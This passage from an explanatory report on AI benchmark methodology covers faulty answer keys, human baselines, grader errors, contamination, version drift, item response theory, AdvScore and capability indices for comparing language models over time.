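| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
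| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For nearly every model, the gain on all questions is about a quarter of the gain on the changed ones, so roughly a quarter of the text-only questions must have had a change that affected scoring. That share is close to the share of faulty questions in the physics study.

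After correction, every model did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. As the calculation predicts, many of these questions had apparently entered the exam because their keys were wrong, not because they were especially hard. Alternatively, the experts may have leaned toward the models' answers, which they saw while making corrections. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, no more than its competitors, so the corrections do not seem to have favored it.

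The corrections did not change the models' ranking, but they made the models look less overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points. Part of the apparent overconfidence came from models being sure of correct answers that the key had marked wrong.

These estimates also limit how high a model can score on the original exam without having seen the answers. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a flawless model would score about 85%. If a quarter of the questions are faulty, it would score between 75% and 80%, because models still get credit on some of them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which is already close to 75%. A score well above this range on uncorrected questions would suggest contamination, since a model is most likely to match a wrong key if it has seen it before.

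### Platinum benchmarks

Older, easier tests have the same problem, although most of their questions were chosen without regard to whether models failed them. Developers tend to retire a test when models reach about 95%, assuming that flaws in the test cause the remaining errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption on 15 tests. They ran several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys, removed contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete questions, and called the results platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

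One problem removed from GSM8K mentioned ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. Another, from SQuAD 2.0, was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A crowd worker had apparently changed "is" to "isn't" to make the question unanswerable.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Keys corrected | Average errors per model before | Average errors per model after |
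|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Winograd schemas | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Bad questions accounted for about three quarters of the errors on SVAMP but only a tenth of those on the Winograd schemas. The developers' assumption was therefore right for some tests and badly wrong for others.

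The GSM8K figures also show where the calculation with 1,000 questions is too pessimistic. Although 27 of the 300 questions were faulty, cleaning removed only about five errors per model. On most of the faulty questions, the models had still given the key's answer, presumably because they read an ambiguous sentence the way its author did. A wrong key distorts scores more than ambiguous wording does. Vendrow and colleagues note that their method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the key, so their counts are minimums.

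The failures that remained were real errors. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". The second "it" refers to the coffee, but most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that it was the pen. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

The best of these models, which were current in January 2025, was already close to perfect on many tests. OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort made no errors on ten of the 15 tests and missed two of the 274 GSM8K problems left after the faulty ones were removed. Mistakes this rare can only be measured on a clean test, and the faulty questions in the original GSM8K sample could easily have hidden them.

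### The people behind a human baseline

People must also be able to answer an adversarial question, and the evidence that they can depends on who was tested and how they worked. Kelly and colleagues describe this in unusual detail for Humanity's First Exam. The four people who answered each family's seed had not written or reviewed it. They worked at their own pace, without word counters or copy and paste. Another person then marked the answers and recorded whether each mistake was the fault of the answerer or the question.

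The four people took a median of a minute and a half per question. All four solved about half of the 315 seeds, and three of the four solved another 29%. Removing the seeds that fewer than three people solved, and then the families that failed an audit, left 136 seeds and raised individual accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8%.

We can infer little about the remaining questions from that rise. At least three of the four people answered each one correctly, so accuracy could not have been below 75%. Even if all the original seeds had been equally hard, and everyone had an 80.3% chance of answering each one correctly, keeping only those with at least three right answers would have raised the recorded accuracy to about 88% by chance alone. A new group of four would probably score below 90.8% on the final questions, because those questions were selected using the first group's correct answers. Selecting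 questions that a model got wrong lowers that model's score in much the same way.

The grader blamed the question for only four of the 248 mistakes. Yet the later audit removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human test, some because their seeds were ambiguous or the answer key was wrong. It is therefore weak evidence that a question is sound when several people give the expected answer, because they may all have missed the same ambiguity.

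### What "easy for people" can mean

The people in this study got one question in five wrong on their first try, even though the tasks were chosen for being simple and anyone could do them. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened, and three of four left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

A human baseline can differ depending on whether it comes from a crowd or a careful individual. If five people each have an independent 80% chance of being right, their majority answer is right about 94% of the time, so a vote makes the question look easier than it is for any one of them. When most people share a misreading, as they did with the treaty, the majority answer is wrong. A larger crowd makes the average more precise but does not make its members more careful. The 10,000 quick answers to the car wash question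 give a very precise estimate of how people answer in haste, while SimpleBench's baseline of nine people is much more affected by chance.

Kelly and colleagues also hold people and models to different standards. A seed counted as easy if three out of four people solved it once, which shows that people generally can solve it, while the family score measures whether a model always solves it. The first standard is enough for choosing adversarial questions, but not for claiming that people are more reliable than models.

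People and models also do badly on different kinds of question. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among people's best categories, but models did badly on them. In broader groups, people scored 76% on mathematics and rule-following, compared with an average of 98% for the models, and 84% on vision, compared with 83%.

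With 19 categories, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.85 to −0.25. The human figures cover all 315 seeds while the model figures cover only the final 136, though the five models used in writing the questions showed the same pattern on the full set. Every seed had to make at least one model fail, so the result may not hold for everyday questions.

Still, a single comparison between people and models is hard to defend, because an exam with more counting would favor people and one with more deduction would favor models, even if each question met the same standard of simplicity. Agreement among people also did not predict which questions models would answer correctly. The 18 models averaged 89% on seeds that all four people had solved and 93% on those that one person had missed.

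### Errors by automatic graders

Graders can mark correct answers wrong. Programs that require an exact match may reject a fraction because the key has a decimal. Phan and colleagues warned reviewers that the automatic screening for Humanity's Last Exam sometimes marked correct model answers wrong. When questions are selected because a model failed them, such an error has the same effect as a wrong key. If every key were correct but the grader rejected 1% of right answers, false failures would make up about 8% of a set built from questions marked wrong for a 90% accurate model, and 33% for a 98% accurate model.

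The exam's makers graded responses with o3-mini, a language model that can recognize equivalent answers. Scale AI notes that a different grader or different instructions could shift results slightly in borderline cases, such as how much rounding to accept. The makers instructed o3-mini not to solve the problem or argue for any other answer, only to decide whether the response matched the key. This keeps grading consistent, but it also means that responses are graded against the key even when the key is wrong.

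Asking a grader to check the reasoning as well may not solve the problem. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models written solutions to physics problems, each with an answer labeled as known to be correct. The share of faulty solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points when the labeled answer was actually the solution's own wrong conclusion. When they attached a wrong answer to a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the additional cases the model blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. So a model that has seen the key is a poor judge of whether the key is right. Auditors learn more by having models solve the question without it, as Vendrow's and Zhai's groups did.

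In Humanity's First Exam, an auditing model flagged about 0.3% of all answers as wrongly rejected. This has a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy, but the exam's strictest score requires 16 right answers in a row. If these errors were random, they would lower a perfect model's score on that measure by nearly five points. The real loss is probably smaller, because grading errors tend to recur on the same few questions. The audit covered only answers marked wrong, so it could not detect wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

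## Comparing models from different years

Comparing an older model with a newer one is difficult even with a correct answer key. The most direct way is to give both models the same questions, but their scores can differ for reasons unrelated to robustness. If the questions have changed too, researchers need a statistical method to put the results on one scale.

### Retests of GPT, Llama and Qwen

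In *Robustness Over Time* (2023), Liu, Cong and colleagues gave the same altered inputs to successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. Revisions of the study added GPT-4o and Qwen3, which are now well behind the best models.

One part of the study used five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a movie review is positive or negative. The researchers altered the instructions, the text to be classified, or both. One altered instruction ended with the meaningless string "5yWbBXztUY", and in one review "happy" became "jovial". The alterations came from existing collections and were mostly generated by programs that attacked older, smaller models. Adding a meaningless string doesn't make a question adversarial in the usual sense, but the collection of altered texts also drew on Adversarial NLI, whose statements people wrote to mislead a model.

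The main measure is the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

relative drop = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered inputs) / accuracy on originals

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a relative drop of 25%. The table gives the drops on movie reviews when the models were given no solved examples first.

| Model version | Altered instructions | Altered reviews | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
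| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 36.7% | 38.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 79.4% | 45.0% | 93.9% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 26.1% | 28.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.4% | 28.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 1.2% | 27.8% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 2.6% | 26.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 20.1% | 46.2% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 6.3% | 29.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 6.5% | 28.8% | 36.8% |
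| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 6.8% | 31.8% | 37.2% |

In the June 2023 versions, altered instructions reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than a third but barely reduced GPT-4's. Within each family, though, later versions were not reliably better. GPT-4 got worse in April 2024, and GPT-4o barely changed in six months. Llama and Qwen did not improve steadily either, and their larger models were not always more robust than their smaller ones.

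Some of these figures probably measure whether a model followed the answer format rather than how robust it was. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 classified only 18.9% of the unaltered reviews correctly, although guessing would give about 50%. Liu and colleagues found that it often ignored the required format. Llama models had a similar problem on another task, often conveying the right meaning without using the exact label.

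Dividing by a very low original accuracy can also produce strange results. On one task with two possible answers, the largest Llama 3 chat model had a relative drop of −634%, meaning it was over seven times as accurate on the altered inputs as on the originals. Its original accuracy must therefore have been below 14%, so the figure results from a problem with the test rather than from unusual robustness.

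Another suspicious result comes from RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. All seven versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost exactly 19.7% of their accuracy on altered questions when given three solved examples first. They may all have given the same label to every question, in which case the drop reflects only the different proportions of each label in the original and altered sets.

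A second part of the study tested whether models could reject false answers. The researchers used a small model, Mistral-7B, to generate wrong answers to questions, wrong replies in conversations and wrong summaries of news articles, and people helped select them. Each tested model then chose between a true answer and a false one, so guessing would score 50%.

GPT-4o improved from 66.9% to 76.6% on conversations and from 70.5% to 80.8% on questions between May and November 2024, but its score on summaries fell from 81.1% in August to 60.2% in November. GPT-4's score on questions fell from 76.1% in its January 2024 version to 64.7% in its April version. Most Llama and Qwen models scored within a few points of 50%, so their results can't show which versions were more robust. The small Llama 3 chat model was an exception. It scored 68.7% on questions, compared with 57.8% for the much larger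 version.

Liu and colleagues conclude that updates do not inherently make models more robust. Their results show that a new version can do worse on inputs that the previous one handled well. They are weaker evidence about whether robustness improved overall, because answer formats affected many of the scores and the biggest improvement, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, was between model families.

### Different models under the same name

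Companies can replace a model without changing the name customers use for it. From late January 2024, Liu and colleagues repeated the classification tests every week on the models OpenAI offered as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between February 12 and 19, GPT-3.5's accuracy on unaltered inputs fell on three tasks and rose on a fourth. The likely reason is that OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version on February 16, according to its release notes. GPT-4's results hardly changed during the weekly tests.

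A researcher who tested GPT-3.5 in January and again in March would have tested two different models under the same name. Researchers can avoid this by requesting a dated version, if the company offers one. But companies withdraw old versions, and then nobody can test them on new questions. Open-weight models are more useful for long-term comparisons because researchers can keep their own copies.

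### Contamination and private questions

A newer model's training data may include the test questions. Liu and colleagues thought their test data probably overlapped little with the data used to train the models, but they could not check because OpenAI and Meta had not released the training data.

Testers can estimate the effect of contamination by comparing results on public and private questions. Suppose an older model, trained before either set existed, scores 50% on the public questions and 45% on the private ones. A newer model scores 80% and 65%. The private questions seem slightly harder, but that doesn't explain why the newer model gained 30 points on the public questions and only 20 on the private ones. The extra 10 points probably came from contamination, if both sets are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

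Private questions give a better estimate than public ones of how much a model has improved, but a developer can still train the model on similar questions. This can raise its scores on one kind of adversarial question and leave it just as vulnerable to others. Testing a model on a company's servers also means sending the company the questions, so they don't stay completely secret. Outsiders can't check a private answer key, which is a serious drawback because they have found many mistakes in public ones.

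### Prompts, tools and reasoning effort

Test conditions can affect results as much as the model does. When Jo changed the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never answering the car wash question correctly to always answering it correctly. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor at the highest reasoning effort but not at low effort.

Giving both models the same prompt removes one difference between the tests but may still favor one model. Liu and colleagues note that no prompt format works for every task, and that small changes in wording can drastically change the results. A prompt developed on an older model might work poorly on a newer one. Testing both models with several prompts shows whether the result depends on a particular prompt.

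Tools complicate the comparison because a newer model may be better at using them. Testers who take away its search engine and code interpreter learn more about what the model can do unaided but less about what its users will experience. A comparison of products should include the tools that normally come with each one. To find out what changed in the model, testers need to run both models with and without tools, at similar levels of reasoning effort.

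### Item response theory

When models have answered different questions, researchers can't simply compare their percentages. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the version that Sung and colleagues use, the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − d)))

Here, s is the test-taker's skill, d is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The model is called "two-parameter" because it describes each question with two numbers, a and d.

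When skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, it rises to 73% for someone one unit above the question's difficulty and falls to 27% for someone one unit below. With a discrimination of 3, the same two people have chances of 95% and 5%. If discrimination is close to zero, skill hardly matters and everyone's chance is about 50%, so a very low discrimination can reveal an ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?"

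A program adjusts all of these numbers until they fit the record of right and wrong answers as closely as possible. AdvQA, the trivia set from the 2023 writing competition, has 182 questions, which were answered by 172 people and ten models, so the program estimates 364 numbers for the questions and 182 for the test-takers. The people gave 1,839 answers, or about 11 each, so the estimates of their individual skill are rough.

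### AdvScore, step by step

Sung and colleagues use these estimates to calculate AdvScore, which combines the gap between people and models with two measures of a question's quality. The steps below follow one imaginary question, with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.

1. Average the skill of all the people who are above the human average, and do the same for the models. Suppose the results are 1 for people and 0 for models.
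2. Use the formula to find each group's chance of answering correctly. People have a 62.2% chance and models 37.8%, so the margin between them is 0.245.
3. Divide the margin by 1 plus a measure of disagreement, which is how much the predicted chances of a correct answer vary among the most skilled people. With a disagreement of 0.1, the result is 0.245 / 1.1, or 0.223.
4. Calculate the question's discriminability. Sung and colleagues define it using the area under a curve, but for this formula the area is simply a, so discriminability is 1 − e^(−a). With a discrimination of 1, it is 0.632.
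5. Multiply the result of step 3 by 1 plus the discriminability. The final score is 0.223 × 1.632, or about 0.36.

In one line:

AdvScore = margin / (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discriminability)

A positive score means that skilled people are more likely than skilled models to answer correctly. A set's score is the average of its questions' scores. The next table shows how the imaginary question's score changes as models improve and everything else stays the same.

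| Skill of the models | People's chance | Models' chance | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 50.0% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 62.2% | 73.1% | −0.16 |

At a skill of 1.5, the models outperform the people, so the question is no longer adversarial, although its wording and difficulty haven't changed.

### Problems with the score

The adjustment for disagreement has an odd effect when the margin is negative. Sung and colleagues give two real examples. The first asks which compass direction does not appear in the name of any US state. The answer is east, which the people in the example got right and the models mostly got wrong. With a margin of 0.142, a disagreement of 0.097 and a discriminability of 0.760, the formula gives a score of about 0.23. (The published score, 0.25, leaves out the disagreement.)

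The second example asks which country has the world's largest desalination plant. It has a margin of −0.192 and a score of −0.33, which the researchers attribute to the question's ambiguity. But the disagreement of 0.147 raised the score from −0.38 to −0.33, because dividing a negative number by something larger than 1 brings it closer to zero.

A more basic problem is that a single skill number can't show that people and models are good at different questions. The method allows only positive discrimination values, so the group with the higher skill has the higher predicted chance of answering every question correctly. Every question in the set therefore counts as adversarial if people are ahead overall, and none does if models are ahead. This explains why every question in AdvQA had a positive score.

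The same rule can hide questions that are easier for people than for models. Bamboogle is a set of general-knowledge questions that each take two steps to answer. One asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People answered it correctly 45.2% of the time and models 16.7%, yet the question has an AdvScore of −0.365. Sung and colleagues present such cases as evidence that raw success rates are misleading. The cases may instead show the limits of the formula, which predicts that models will do better on this question because they did better on the set as a whole.

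### Four question sets from 2020 to 2024

Sung and colleagues compared AdvQA with three older datasets, TrickMe, FM2 and Bamboogle. TrickMe contains the quiz questions that Wallace and colleagues collected. FM2 contains true and false statements that people wrote from Wikipedia as part of a game. Bamboogle had no human answers, so Sung and colleagues paid 165 people to answer its questions.

| Question set | Margin | Disagreement | Discriminability | AdvScore |
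|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

By 2024, models did better than people on FM2 and Bamboogle, while people still did better on AdvQA and TrickMe. Bamboogle and AdvQA separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally well, but on Bamboogle the models are the stronger group.

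The researchers also calculated scores for each year from 2020 to 2024 by adding models in order of release. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 onward. AdvQA's score declined the least and was the highest by 2024.

The early part of this trend depends on very few models. The only one for 2020 is DPR, a search system. The researchers added an instruction-following version of GPT-3 for 2021 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 2022. The fall from 2020 to 2021 therefore reflects a change from a search system to a language model as well as a year of progress. The researchers added four models for 2023, including GPT-4. For 2024, they added only two versions of Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, so the final scores leave out several of that year's strongest models, such as GPT-4o and o1.

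The choice of models can even make progress appear to reverse. Suppose there are only two models, with skills of 0 and 2. Their average is 1, so only the second model is above it and counts as skilled, and the representative skill is 2. Adding two models with skills of −2 lowers the average to −0.5. The model with a skill of 0 now also counts as skilled, and the representative skill drops to 1. The questions look more adversarial, although neither of the original models has become worse.

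AdvQA's questions date from 2023, while TrickMe came out in 2019, so models had less time to encounter AdvQA's questions in training. That may partly explain AdvQA's slow decline. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that similar questions in training data may have contributed to the fall in FM2's score, and the same could be true of TrickMe. TrickMe's decline is consistent with models becoming more robust, but AdvScore can't show whether they did or whether they remembered similar questions from training.

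### Anchor questions

Anchor questions appear in both the old and the new edition of a test. If a newer model does better on them than an older model did, the difference can't be due to easier questions.

Suppose the 2024 and 2026 editions of a test share 20 anchor questions, and each also has 80 questions of its own. Model A took the 2024 edition, and model B took the 2026 edition.

| Model | Edition | Questions found only in that edition | Anchors | Whole test |
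|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 2026 | 50% | 80% | 56% |

Judging by the whole test, B is only slightly better than A. The anchors suggest a much larger improvement. If they are all equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1, the difference in skill is:

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 1.39

Model B answers only half of the new questions correctly, so those questions must be 1.39 units harder than the anchors. The formula predicts that model A would get about 20% of them right. The scores barely rose because the test had become harder.

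This calculation needs more than 20 anchors to be reliable. If B's true accuracy on such questions is 80%, its score on 20 of them will typically be off by about nine percentage points.

### When the link between tests breaks

Anchors have to stay in use for years, which gives them more time to leak. Suppose B is no better than A but has memorized eight of the 20 anchors. It gets those eight right and half of the other 12, for a total of 14, or 70%. The calculation then gives B a false advantage of 0.85 units. It also makes the new questions seem 0.85 units harder than they are, because B got only half of them right. Other models tested on the 2026 edition may then get inflated estimates, even if the anchors were not in their training data.

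Comparing the anchors with one another can reveal the problem, because B answers eight of them perfectly and the rest no better than A does. Testers can remove anchors that have suddenly become much easier than the others, but this works only while most anchors are still secure.

An uneven improvement can produce the same pattern. Suppose ten of the anchors test logic and ten ask the model to count objects in a picture. The older model scores 50% on both kinds, and the newer one scores 90% on logic and 50% on counting. Its total is again 14 out of 20, an apparent gain of 0.85 units. The gain would have been 2.20 units if all the anchors had tested logic, and zero if all had tested counting. The estimate of progress therefore depends on the mix of anchors, and removing the ones that became easier would remove evidence of real improvement.

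The problem is worse when people and models are measured on the same scale. On Humanity's First Exam, people struggled with logic and models struggled with counting, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. Which group looked better would depend on the mix of anchor questions.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Models can link tests too, if the same ones take both. Ho and colleagues used this approach in the widest attempt so far to compare models from different years. They applied a curve like the one in item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions:

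expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The data contain 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the total if all 179 models had taken all 38 benchmarks. A model from 2020 and one from 2025 may have no benchmark in common, but a chain of other models and shared benchmarks can still connect them. The benchmarks include several adversarial sets: Adversarial NLI, SimpleBench, and two built using adversarial filtering, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and WinoGrande (Winograd-style sentences).

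The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. This gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The formula predicts that GPT-4 would score about 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 about 93%. WinoGrande is nearly saturated, so it shows only a ten-point difference between these two models, which are far apart on harder tests.

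Frontier capability rose by an average of 0.55 units a year. The rate seems to have roughly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, several months before reasoning models began to appear. The data end on November 17, 2025, according to Ho's post about the work, so they leave out Gemini 3 Pro and later models.

Epoch AI, which led the study with funding from Google DeepMind, has since turned it into a regularly updated index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. The speed at which scores rise on one test can be misleading because tests differ in slope, which is how sharply scores rise as models become more capable. In the *Methodology*'s figures, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty but different slopes.

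| Capability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point improvement on the index raises a WeirdML score by 20 points and an ARC-AGI score by 47. Scores on an adversarial set can also jump, because its questions are about equally hard and once a model can answer one, it can soon answer most of them.

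The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing, because scores near 0% or 100% are poor evidence of how capable a model is.

Linking tests statistically does not fix problems in the original scores. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but other results came from outside sources that used different prompts and tools. When a model had several results from different setups, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. This is a reasonable way to estimate a model's best performance, but it hides the sensitivity to wording and setup that a robustness measure should reveal.

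### Can one number represent robustness?

A single number predicts a model's benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. A model that does well on most tests will therefore usually do well on an adversarial one too.

Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of nearly the same data, which found that two numbers explained most of the variation. One measured general capability, and the other distinguished models that were strong in programming but weak in vision and mathematics. A single score for general capability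 may therefore miss differences in robustness too.

An overall index would also be slow to reveal a loss of robustness. Adversarial sets make up only a small part of the 38 benchmarks, so a model could get worse at them and still rise on the index by improving at programming and mathematics. If nobody has run the newest models on an old set such as Adversarial NLI, the formula can only predict their scores. It would predict high ones because it assumes that a more capable model does better on everything.

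The formula also treats an adversarial set like any other hard set. It assigns a high difficulty to any set that most models do badly on, whether the set contains trick questions or research mathematics. It doesn't include human performance, so it can't show that most adults would find the trick questions easy and the research mathematics impossible.

Researchers could use an index of general capability, estimated from ordinary tests alone, to predict each model's score on an adversarial set and see how far the actual score falls short. Suppose an older model is predicted to score 60% but scores 45%, and its successor is predicted to score 80% but scores 65%. The successor scores 20 points higher, but both models fall short by 15 points, so general capability can account for the whole rise. If the successor scored 78% instead, its shortfall would be only two points, which would be much better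 evidence of greater robustness.

The prediction of a model's score on an adversarial set can't depend on the adversarial scores themselves, or the formula will adjust the set's difficulty until the average shortfall is close to zero. Matched pairs of questions avoid this problem. For example, Fascendini and colleagues' riddles come in an original and an altered version, so a model's score on the originals can serve as the baseline for its score on the altered versions. Newly written pairs would make a better baseline, because the original riddles may have been in the training data. If later models narrow the gap by doing better on the altered versions rather than worse on the originals, they have become more robust to that kind of change.
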